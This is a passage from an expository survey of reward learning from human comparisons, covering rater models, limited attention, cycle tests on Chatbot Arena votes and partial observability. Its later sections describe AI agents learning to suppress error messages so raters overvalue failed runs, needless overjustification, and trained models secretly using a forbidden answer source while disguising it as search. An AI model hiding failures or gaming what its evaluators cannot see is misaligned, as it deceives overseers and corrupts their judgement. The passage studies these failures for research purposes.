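None of the standard models guarantees that the inferred reward leads to the best policy if the observer is wrong about the person's discount factor or about what the person's actions lead to. For example, suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.98 gets no reward from pressing a button and is indifferent to it, but an observer assumes a factor of 0.99. The observer could explain the indifference with a reward of 9,900 now and −10,000 one step later, since 9,900 − 0.99 × 10,000 = 0. With the person's real discount factor, however, this reward makes pressing the button worth 9,900 − 0.98 × 10,000 = 100. A system that adopted the reward and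 used the right discount factor would choose the button over anything worth less than 100. Multiplying both amounts by ten would fit the indifference equally well but make the error ten times larger.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how far the inferred reward can be from the true one. They define a distance that is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They prove that any error in the discount factor or the assumed consequences of actions, however small, can put the inferred reward about 0.5 from the true one.

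A slight error in the predicted behaviour can be even worse, leaving the inferred reward at a distance close to 1 from the true one. For example, a Boltzmann rater with β = 1 who values A over B by 0.01 picks A 50.25% of the time, and one who values B over A by the same amount picks A 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the predicted rate is enough to mistake one rater for the other.

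Skalse and Abate's result looks much bleaker than Hong and colleagues' second theorem, partly because the two groups measure distance differently. Hong and colleagues treat gaps of 0.01 and −0.01 as nearly the same, whereas Skalse and Abate treat them as opposites because they lead to opposite policies. Which measure is more useful depends on how careful the rater is. If β is 1, the options hardly differ in value and confusing them does little harm, but if β is 0.01, the same choice frequencies mean that the options differ by a whole unit.

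Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, which is seldom true, and that they don't establish how often log-concavity holds. But Skalse and Abate's own analysis covers the worst case, so a single strange reward can break a guarantee. They accept that ruling out implausible rewards could restore some guarantees. The button reward seems a good one to exclude, since people rarely gain thousands of units from something and lose them again a moment later. In practice, it is difficult to exclude such rewards without also excluding the true one.

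### Judging a path by its rewards or its decisions

Raters who compare stretches of behaviour, such as clips of a robot, may not be judging what the reward model assumes. Most methods assume that people judge a stretch by its partial return, meaning the total reward collected during it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge it by its regret, meaning how much value its decisions lost compared with the best possible ones. If actions have predictable results,

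regret = best total from the start − (reward collected + best total from the end).

Both models add Boltzmann noise, so the log-odds of choosing one path over another equal its advantage in partial return or in regret.

Suppose a delivery van is five moves from its destination. Each move subtracts 1 from its score, a coin adds 1 and arriving adds 50, so the best possible score from the start is 45. On one path, the van makes two moves away from the destination and picks up a coin on the second. On the other, it makes two moves towards the destination.

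| | Away, with a coin | Towards the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Reward collected | −1 | −2 |
| Best total from the end | 43 | 47 |
| Regret | 3 | 0 |
| Chance of being chosen under partial return | 73% | 27% |
| Chance of being chosen under regret | 5% | 95% |

The partial-return and regret models also differ in how they account for luck. A winning lottery ticket gives a high partial return, but buying it was a bad decision if tickets lose money on average. When results are uncertain, regret depends on the expected loss from each decision, whatever happens afterwards.

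Even if people judge by partial return, comparing short paths may not reveal the right policy. Both of the van's paths have two moves, so adding 2 to the reward for every move adds 4 to each path and leaves the predicted choices the same. But the reward for each move is now 1 instead of −1, so the van does best by driving around forever. The earlier theorem about comparisons avoids this problem by assuming that raters compare whole sequences of events. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine the best policies, even if raters never make a mistake.

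To find out which model fits people better, they taught online workers a delivery game with known rewards, then asked them to choose between pairs of short paths. After excluding people who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually made. The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

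The regret model also produced nearly optimal policies more often than the partial return model when Knox and colleagues fitted rewards to small sets of roughly 20 to 90 choices. With about 180 or more choices, both models always produced nearly optimal policies. However, Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons only to improve the partial return model's results, and without those comparisons it led to policies worse than moving at random.

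### Changing the rater instead of the model

If people don't choose as the model assumes, one can try to change how they choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this with versions of the delivery game:

- They displayed each path's partial return or regret, without telling people to use it.
- They taught people to calculate one of these quantities and choose by it, with practice and feedback. Some people then made their choices in the same game and others in a new one about a spaceship.
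- They changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making".

The table shows how often people's choices matched the intended rule, first in a control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Intervention | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
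|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the numbers had a large effect, but developers couldn't do this in practice because they would already need to know the reward. Training people in the same game also worked for both rules. In the new game, training people to use regret did not change their choices, perhaps because the calculation was tiring. They found it harder to concentrate than people trained to use partial return. Changing the question had a clear effect only for partial return. In a further experiment with random outcomes, a question designed to favour a third rule instead moved people towards regret.

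The groups were small, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded many people for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. In the first training experiment, they excluded 1 of the 11 people who learned to use regret, but 9 of 19 in each of the other two groups. The people left in each group may therefore have differed from those in the other groups in more than their training.

A closer fit to the assumed model also didn't always produce a better reward. Training people to use partial return in the original game made their choices fit that model much better, but the rewards inferred from those choices led to good policies less often than the control group's did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the problem of adding a constant to the reward for every move.

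### Recovering a preference or instilling one

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their values, not the values themselves. This is easy to defend within their experiments because they told every participant what each square was worth. If training made those values easier to infer, it helped to recover them. But raters of AI outputs have their own values, and developers have no list of correct values to check the results against.

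The training also changed the question by asking people who had learned to use partial return which path had "the highest score so far", so their labels recorded the result of a calculation. This would help raters who made mistakes while trying to maximize the score so far, but it would require raters who cared about where the path was heading to ignore that.

People's ratings of the rules suggest that both happened. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people taught to use regret rated their rule 6.3 on average, while those taught partial return rated theirs 4.2. Having just learned the rules may have raised both ratings, but it doesn't easily explain the difference. The control group's choices also matched regret more often than partial return. Teaching regret therefore seems to have helped people do what they were already trying to do, while teaching partial return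 got them to follow a rule they only half accepted.

Raters may also change their answers without being trained to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people chose differently when they believed their choices would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it norms they wanted it to follow. Such labels show how people want the system to behave, which may differ from what they would choose for themselves.

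In the medicine example, developers could ask "Which answer is more accurate?" instead of "Which answer do you prefer?" This would help recover the preferences of users who care most about accuracy, but it would impose that standard on users who mainly want reassurance. It would also do little to correct the errors of raters who believe the wrong answer.

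## Limited attention: close calls and hidden differences

Raters who know what they want can still pick the wrong answer because they don't notice its flaws. How much they notice varies between comparisons, since a garbled sentence stands out but a wrong dosage may not. A single β for all comparisons can't represent this variation, so scores fitted with the Bradley–Terry model can only approximate such raters' choices.

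### Fitting scores when no true score exists

Even unlimited labels would show only how often raters pick each answer in each pair. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no scores can reproduce those frequencies, fitting produces the approximation with the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence.

To check this, they simulated choices that no set of scores can reproduce exactly, in a setup where they knew which scores came closest. The fitted scores typically differed from those by 0.25 with 128 labels and by 0.07 with 131,072. The predicted choice probabilities were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points when the simulated choices followed a Bradley–Terry model.

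Conversely, a model can fit the data perfectly even if nobody has preferences. Pukdee and colleagues prove that scores can reproduce the choice probabilities whenever the chosen and rejected answers come from independent sources. Suppose a developer takes every chosen answer from a strong language model and every rejected answer from a weak one. A Bradley–Terry model can fit these data exactly, although nobody has compared the answers. Each answer's score is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the strong model is to write it than the weak one. An answer that the strong model gives 6% of the time and the weak model 2% scores ln 3, or about 1.1.

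### When attention is costly

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, asks what the fitted scores mean when raters have limited attention. Xing assumes that

log-odds of picking an answer = default + β × true difference.

The true difference is the rater's informed preference, meaning how much more they would value that answer than the other after taking in everything relevant. The default covers anything that influences the choice regardless of value, such as the answers' order or format. The formula is the same as the earlier one for the medicine raters, except that the default and β can now differ between comparisons. Xing assumes that β is never negative.

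The formula is based on rational inattention, the economist Christopher Sims's theory that attention takes effort, so people learn more about their options only if the improvement in their choice is worth that effort. The theory measures information by how much it reduces uncertainty, with the result of a fair coin toss counting as 0.69 units, and assumes that each unit takes the same effort, λ.

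Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, derived the best strategy for such a person. For two options that the person sometimes picks, the log-odds of choosing one over the other equal the difference in payoff divided by λ, plus a term that depends on what the person expected beforehand. β is therefore 1/λ. As information becomes harder to process, choices depend less on the actual payoffs and more on expectations.

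This can explain the medicine example without assuming that raters are foolish. Suppose a rater gains 1 for picking the correct answer and loses 1 for each unit of information used, and the more confident of two answers is correct in 68% of cases. The best strategy then has β = 1 and a default of 2 in favour of the confident answer. When that answer is wrong, the log-odds of picking it are 2 − 1 = 1, so the rater picks it 73% of the time. Across all comparisons, the rater is still right 73% of the time, compared with 68% for always picking the confident answer.

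If the effort per unit of information were halved, β would rise to 2 and the default would fall to 1. The rater would pick the confident answer only 27% of the time when it was wrong. If the effort per unit stayed at 1 but confident answers were correct in more than 73% of cases, checking would not be worth the effort, and the rater would always pick the confident answer.

Xing says that rational inattention motivates the formula but does not imply it in general. In that theory, the default depends only on the rater's expectations and the effort of acquiring information. Xing lets the default take any value so that it can include other influences. The formula can therefore also describe bored or hurried raters who use their attention badly.

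### Two kinds of even split

Raters may split evenly between two answers because the answers are about equally good, or because the raters missed a large difference between them. Xing calls these comparisons "hard because close" and "hard because hidden".

Suppose two summaries are equally good, so the true difference is 0 and raters pick each one half the time. Suppose also that two pieces of code look alike, but one has a security flaw that makes it worse by 4. If hardly anyone notices the flaw, β might be 0.01, and raters would pick the safe code 51% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons would score both pairs as nearly tied. Training on those scores would barely penalise the flaw, and a slight preference for the flawed code's layout could outweigh that penalty.

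Detecting a hidden difference can take many labels. Suppose a developer knows that there is no default and that one answer is better by 1, but not which one. Xing proves that identifying the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 labels if β is 1, 325 if β is 0.1, and about 32,400 if β is 0.01. A simple majority vote would need about 1,100 labels if β is 0.1.

The number of labels needed grows as 1/β² because sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels. Raters pick the better answer about 52.5% of the time at β = 0.1 and about 50.25% at β = 0.01, so the margin over chance is ten times smaller and detecting it takes 100 times as many labels. When β is small, doubling it helps as much as quadrupling the number of labels. Giving raters time to check the answers would therefore save money if it doubled β and raised the cost per label less than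 fourfold.

Choosing comparisons cleverly doesn't remove this limit. With a fixed β, an extra label is most informative about the difference in value when raters are evenly split, so a developer might always ask about the most evenly split pairs. If raters are split because nobody noticed the difference, each new label is close to a coin toss, and the developer could spend much of the budget on comparisons that raters can't judge.

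### The cycle test

Uneven attention can be detectable from the labels. If a Bradley–Terry model fits, the log-odds around any cycle of comparisons must sum to zero. In the earlier example with choice probabilities of 73%, 88% and 95%, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are 1, 2 and −3.

Xing proves that a set of scores can reproduce the log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of compared answers. If such scores exist, each one in the cycle is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is zero. Conversely, if every cycle adds up to zero, one can give some answer a score of zero and find any other answer's score by adding the log-odds along a chain of comparisons between them. Every chain gives the same score, because two chains with different totals would form a cycle with a nonzero sum.

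*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) traces the condition to a 1955 paper by Good and gives an equivalent version in probabilities. If raters make the three comparisons independently, the cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" must be as likely as the reverse cycle. In the example, each has a probability of about 3%.

The log-odds pass the test when there is no default and β is the same for every pair, because they are then the true differences multiplied by a constant. They usually fail when β varies between pairs.

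The labels can fail the cycle test and still satisfy a weaker condition, weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least half the time. This condition rules out a cycle in which strict majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Psychologists have reported violations of it since Amos Tversky's work in 1969. Uneven attention without a default can't produce such a cycle, because a β of zero or more never puts the worse answer ahead.

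Toyoda (2026) points out in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* that finding no violation in a dataset is also weak evidence that the condition holds. The usual tests assume transitivity until the data contradict it, so they may miss violations when there are too few labels. Toyoda's test assumes that transitivity fails until the data establish it. Even a dataset that passes this test might not fit a Bradley–Terry model.

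### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Developers usually fit a Bradley–Terry model without running the cycle test. Xing gives an example in which most raters pick the better answer in every pair, but the fitted scores rank the answers incorrectly.

Three answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and there is no default. For example, A might be a thorough explanation that raters only skim, B short and correct, and C short and obviously wrong when seen beside B. In the table, ε is a small positive number, and raters compare each pair equally often.

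| Pair | True difference | β | Actual log-odds | Fitted log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | −2ε/3 |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 8ε/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 10ε/3 |

The actual log-odds around the cycle add up to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so no scores can reproduce them. To find the best approximation, set C's score to zero and call the other two scores x and y. At the best fit, the number of wins that the model predicts for each answer equals its actual number of wins, since otherwise raising or lowering that answer's score would improve the fit. For small log-odds, the probability of winning is approximately 1/2 plus a quarter of the log-odds. Each answer's predicted log-odds against the other two must therefore add up to its actual total:

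- for A, (x − y) + x = ε + ε = 2ε;
- for B, (y − x) + y = −ε + 5ε = 4ε.

The solution is x = 8ε/3 and y = 10ε/3, so B scores higher than A.

The same reversal happens when the log-odds are not tiny. If ε is 0.4, raters pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. Solving the exact equations gives scores of 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The model then predicts that A beats B only 47% of the time.

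B comes first because it beats C by so much. Its two winning percentages add up to 128 (40 + 88), while A's add up to 120 (60 + 60). B's large margin over C mostly reflects how easily raters can tell the two apart. It would be good evidence of B's quality if β were the same for every pair.

Social choice theorists call this way of ranking the Borda rule, which orders candidates by their average result against all the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry reward models as behaving like this rule when nothing restricts the scores they can give. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, had already shown that models of this kind don't always follow the majority. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) adds that they can contradict the majority even when every pair appears equally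 often. Xing shows that uneven attention is enough to cause the problem, even if all raters have the same consistent values.

The ranking also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. In the small-ε version of the example, A comes first if raters see the pair A and B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, even though the raters' values and attention are unchanged.

Following the majority in each pair would give the correct order here, but not in the medicine example, where the default makes most raters pick the wrong answer.

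### Reward, attention and default

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the labels fit any true values. Here they fit any true values combined with any levels of attention, because the default in each comparison can account for whatever the values and attention leave unexplained.

If defaults were ruled out, an answer that usually beats another would have to be better, but the labels still wouldn't determine by how much. In the three-answer example, the true values could be 100, 1 and 0 instead of 2, 1 and 0. The labels would be the same if β were ε/99 for A and B and ε/100 for A and C. The sizes of the differences matter when a system has to choose between a safe action and a gamble.

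A consistent preference for some format causes a different problem, because the cycle test doesn't detect it. Suppose β is 1 for every pair and raters like a confident tone, which adds 2 to an answer's appeal regardless of its content.

| Answer | True value | Appeal of tone | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and wrong | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Qualified and correct | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Confident and correct | 1 | 2 | 3 |

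The scores reproduce the raters' choices perfectly, so the labels show no sign of error. But each score is the sum of the answer's value and the appeal of its tone, and the wrong answer scores higher than one of the correct ones. The cycle test can show that scores are faulty, but passing it is not evidence that they measure value.

### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing applied the cycle test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. The data covered 57,477 contests between 64 models. Xing left out ties (31% of the contests) and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group that remained had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

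Xing measures how badly the votes fail the test by splitting the log-odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that they can't. The cyclic share is the cyclic part's fraction of the sum of squared log-odds, with each pair weighted by its number of votes. It is 31% in the three-answer example.

The cyclic share in the Chatbot Arena votes was 4.2%. Some of this comes from chance, because a limited number of votes gives only estimates of the true probabilities. Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from a fitted Bradley–Terry model and found an average cyclic share of 2.5%. Under that model, a share of 4.2% or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008).

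The excess over chance is evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, but it is small. After allowing for noise, Xing estimates that using scores instead of the true probabilities loses about 0.0013 bits per vote, out of a maximum of one bit. The result weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted each tie as half a win for each model, and it was no longer significant when Xing also included pairs with few votes.

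Uneven attention is only one possible cause of cycles. Xing warns that pooling votes from different people and prompts can also create them. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) explains how this can happen with as few as three raters. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

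Differences between prompts can have the same effect, since one language model may be best at code and another at poetry. A reward model scores individual answers to a given prompt, so it might represent each person's preferences well even if votes comparing whole language models form cycles.

When Xing compared types of prompt, the excess was largest for coding, smaller for creative writing and absent for mathematics. The cyclic share for coding was 8.1%, compared with 4.5% expected from noise, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088). Xing considers this pattern suggestive because code is hard to evaluate, but so are many mathematical answers.

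### Response times and gaze

Labels can't separate a close call from a hidden difference, so developers would need other evidence. One candidate is how long raters take. Psychologists often use the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence and decides when the balance in favour of one option reaches a threshold. A larger difference in value produces stronger evidence, so the person decides faster and more consistently. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that the model reduces to Bradley–Terry if one ignores the times.

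In an appendix, Xing analyzes an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, trying to pick the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so Xing knew the size of the true difference in each trial, on a scale from 0 to 3. β, which measures how strongly this difference affected a person's choices, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across people.

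Responses took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when their distances from it differed most. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better and by how much, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference alone. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, far more than the choice but still very little.

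The experiment also recorded where people looked. Looking at one bar for a second longer was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of picking it, almost as much as one extra step of true difference. This looks like a default, but Xing cautions that people may also look longer at a bar because they are already inclined to pick it.

The experiment varied differences that people could see, so it doesn't establish that response times can reveal hidden ones. A rater who doesn't notice a flaw gets no evidence from it, so in the drift-diffusion model they would take as long to choose as if the two answers were equally good.

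Response times can also mislead when people adjust their effort to the problem. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (Gonçalves, 2026) shows that someone who can see in advance how hard a problem is will decide quickly if it is very easy, and also if it is so hard that more thought isn't worth the effort. A developer who assumed that quick choices express strong preferences would then misread guesses on very hard problems as strong preferences.

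Gonçalves suggests measuring a problem's difficulty by offering a small bonus for picking one of the options, because the bonus sways people more when the problem is harder. But it should also sway raters who know that two answers are equally good, so it may not distinguish close calls from hidden differences either.

The evidence from ratings of language models is discouraging so far. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers, with four ratings per comparison. They trained reward models to give larger score gaps to comparisons that a rater decided faster than others, and these models performed poorly. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest the times were hard to interpret because raters also had to grade and justify their choices.

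Treating agreement between raters as the sign of a strong preference worked better. It raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points over an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. But agreement is ambiguous in the same way as the labels, because raters divide evenly over hidden differences as well as close calls.

Response times may be more useful for combining raters who want different things. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A by 2 and 30% prefer answer B by 6. Raters as a whole value B more by 0.4 on average, but with β = 1 they pick A 62% of the time. In the drift-diffusion model, the raters who prefer B take less than half as long to decide as those who prefer A, which shows that their preference is stronger.

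*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that choices and response times together can recover the average preference, even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. The method worked on simulated data and on an experiment on choices between earlier and later rewards. It assumes everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding, so a naturally hasty rater would seem to have strong preferences.

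A more direct way to find hidden differences is to increase raters' attention and see whether their choices change. If more time or a reliable reference raises β without altering the default, the log-odds will move towards the better answer, or stay where they were if the two answers are equally good. Xing recommends experiments on the effects of time, access to information and help from AI. They would need to check that the help doesn't introduce a new default, since a persuasive AI assistant could shift raters' choices without helping them notice anything. The experiments can't reveal a flaw that no rater could detect from the material provided.

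## Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can't detect some flaws, however closely they look, because the evidence isn't in what they see. A user who asks a chatbot to look something up doesn't see the pages it read, and someone who asks a coding assistant to install a program may see only a short log. Researchers call this partial observability. The theorem that comparisons determine the best policy assumes that raters see everything. Lang and colleagues keep the theorem's assumption of Boltzmann choices and work out what changes when raters must guess what they didn't see.

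### What raters believe happened

In the paper's main example, an AI agent installs drivers for a graphics card. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package that needs the drivers. Raters compare runs by reading the log of each run. The agent can keep error messages out of the log by adding a short instruction to its command, but a successful installation appears in the log either way.

The drivers are worth 1 to the rater, and a working copy of CUDA is worth another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. So a run that stops after the drivers is worth 1, a run with a visible failure is worth −4, and a run with a hidden failure is worth −5.

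Stopping and hiding a failure produce the same log, which reports the drivers and nothing else. The rater's belief is the probability they give to each sequence of events that could have produced the log they read. Lang and colleagues assume that the rater uses these probabilities to work out an expected value:

apparent value of a log = sum over possible events of (belief in the events, given the log) × (true value of the events).

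A rater who thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure values the silent log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. That is 2 more than the −4 the rater assigns to a log that reports a failure, so with β = 1 the rater picks the silent log 88% of the time.

Standard reward-model fitting treats these labels as if the rater had seen the whole run. It therefore scores a hidden failure 2 higher than a visible one, although the rater would value it 1 lower if they saw everything. Given unlimited labels, and logs that depend only on what happened, standard fitting recovers the apparent value of each run. Training on the scores then favours whatever looks best to raters.

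### How much suspicion prevents hiding

Suppose attempts to install CUDA succeed half the time. The table shows each policy's true average value, followed by its apparent average value to raters with different levels of suspicion about silent logs.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value | Apparent value at 50% suspicion | Apparent value at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
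| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

The agent learns to hide errors at 50% suspicion, because hiding them looks best to raters, and to log them at 90%. The switch comes at 5/6, or about 83%, where a silent log looks as bad as a reported failure. The general threshold is 5/(5 + penalty for hiding), so it falls if raters mind concealment more. Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents with many combinations of suspicion and penalty, and the agents' behaviour changed where the formula predicts.

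Raters can judge the odds correctly and still produce labels that lead to a wrong reward model. Suppose half of the silent logs they compare come from hidden failures and half from stopping, and the raters correctly put the chance of a hidden failure at 50%. Training on their labels teaches the agent to hide errors every time, so every later silent log comes from a hidden failure. Each of those logs is worth −5, but the reward model still scores it at −2.

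The gap between apparent and true value would close if raters knew exactly how the trained agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, which Lang and colleagues consider unrealistic. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove a related result in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*: people who know an AI assistant's policy can form well-calibrated beliefs even if the assistant limits what they see. If the policy keeps changing, they also need to know how it changes. One practical response would be to collect new labels after each round of training, once raters have learned what silent logs now mean. In this example, if raters discovered the hiding, their suspicion would rise above 83%, and the next round of training would favour logging errors.

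### When suspicion rewards needless work

More suspicion doesn't always help. If attempts to install CUDA succeed only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value | Apparent value at 50% suspicion | Apparent value at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

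Raters with 50% suspicion again teach the agent to hide errors. Raters with 90% suspicion teach it to make an attempt that will probably fail, because stopping looks too much like hiding a failure. Hiding errors looks better than stopping at every level of suspicion, because it produces either a visible success or the same log as stopping.

Lang and colleagues' second example concerns unwanted reports. An agent installs the programming language Python and can then try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. Installing NumPy is worth 5, a failed attempt is worth −1, and half of the attempts succeed. This time the ordinary log shows only failures, so a log with no failure could mean that NumPy works or that the agent never tried to install it. The agent can also produce a long report that proves success, but reading it lowers the rater's payoff by 1.

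Compared with stopping after Python, an attempt with the ordinary log is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2 on average, and an attempt with the long report is worth 1.5. If raters think a silent log has a 10% chance of meaning success, they value it at 0.5. The ordinary attempt then appears to be worth 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.25, and the agent learns to write the long report. If raters think the chance is 90%, they value a silent log at 4.5, and the agent learns to skip NumPy because trying would risk a visible failure. The agent switches from writing the long report to skipping NumPy at 30%, and it never learns to make the ordinary attempt, whatever chance the raters assign.

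### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

To describe these failures in general, Lang and colleagues define two kinds of error. A policy's overestimation error is the average amount by which raters value its runs too highly, counting a run as zero if they don't overvalue it. Its underestimation error is the average amount by which they value its runs too little, calculated in the same way. They then compare the policy that looks best with the policy that is best:

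- The policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent value than the best policy.
- The policy shows overjustification if it has a lower underestimation error and a lower true value than the best policy.

Hiding errors is deceptive inflation because it leads raters to overvalue failed attempts. When half of the attempts fail and raters have 50% suspicion, they overvalue each hidden failure by 3, for an average error of 1.5. Making the attempt that will probably fail is overjustification, because it removes an underestimation error of 5.4 but lowers the true value by 3.5. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who could explain the past week's work to an advisor in 15 minutes but spends the whole weekly hour on it, leaving no time to plan.

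Their first theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log. Under that assumption, if the best policy doesn't look best to the raters, and standard training produces one that looks best but isn't, the learned policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. This difference is larger for the learned policy than for the best policy, because the learned policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value. The learned policy must therefore have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both. The same reasoning applies to direct preference optimization, which trains a system on labels without fitting a separate reward model.

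The theorem classifies failures but doesn't show how common or serious they are. In the first table, hiding errors loses only 0.5. The categories are also broader than their names suggest. An agent that skips NumPy because raters trust silent logs fits both categories, since raters overvalue its runs and it never has a quiet success for them to undervalue. Neither definition requires the agent to intend to mislead.

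In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on tasks where only the results were scored, not how the models reached them. In a question-answering task, use of a forbidden source of answers rose from under 1% to nearly 100%. The models passed this off as ordinary searching in only about 5% to 15% of cases, and misconduct didn't rise comparably in two other tasks. The experiment supports the general worry that training leads models to exploit whatever an evaluation leaves out, but it didn't involve human raters or their beliefs.

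Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant that shares a person's goals exactly can still do best by withholding information from them. One reason is that people make Boltzmann errors. Suppose option A is better than option B by either 2 or 10, with equal probability, so that A is the right choice in both cases. With β = 1, a person who knows the actual difference picks B 12% of the time when it is 2 and almost never when it is 10, or 6% of the time overall. A person who knows only that A is better by 6 on average picks B 0.2% of the time.

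### What known beliefs leave undetermined

Standard fitting goes wrong partly because it assumes that raters see everything. Lang and colleagues therefore ask what a developer could infer if the developer knew exactly what raters saw and believed. With unlimited labels, the developer could work out the apparent value of every log, up to a constant. Each apparent value is a weighted average of unknown true values, and the developer knows the weights.

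Their second theorem states that these averages determine the true values up to the usual constant and an ambiguity. The ambiguity is the set of changes to the true values that cancel out in the average for every log and can be produced by assigning values to individual steps. The second condition applies because they treat the value of a run as the sum of the values of its steps. Two sets of values that differ by such a change predict exactly the same labels.

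In the CUDA example, a rater who sees a log of a successful run can't tell whether the agent had turned on error hiding, and values the run at 11 either way. Suppose the rater thinks the two explanations are equally likely. A developer could add 100 to the value of success with hiding and subtract 100 from the value of success without it, and the average would still be 11. No comparison could reveal the change, but an agent trained on the new values would always turn on hiding, or never would if the signs were reversed. The labels fit both sets of values, so they don't determine the best policy. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which some values that fit the labels lead to worse policies than the standard method does.

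The ambiguity vanishes if the only change that meets both conditions is no change at all. This happens if raters can tell all runs apart, but it can also happen when they can't. In the NumPy example, the developer can work out the value of stopping after Python from three runs whose logs have only one explanation:

(Python, then a failed NumPy attempt) − (a failed NumPy attempt without Python) + (stopping at once).

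The failed attempts cancel out, leaving only the value of Python, so the apparent value of the silent log contains just one unknown. If raters are 90% confident that silence means success, and they value the silent log at 4.5 more than stopping after Python, a quiet success must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5 more.

This method doesn't work for CUDA, because a completely empty log is ambiguous too. The agent may have stopped immediately, or it may have tried to install CUDA without the drivers and hidden the failure.

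### Building beliefs into the fit

Lang and colleagues tested both fitting methods on simulated raters in four cases. They used the raters' exact choice probabilities, so a shortage of labels can't explain any of the failures.

| Case | Best policy | Learned by standard fitting | Learned with known beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Try, log errors | Try, hide errors | Try, hide errors |
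| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Stop | Try, log errors | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 90% trust | Try, ordinary log | Stop | Try, ordinary log |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 10% trust | Try, ordinary log | Try, long report | Try, ordinary log |

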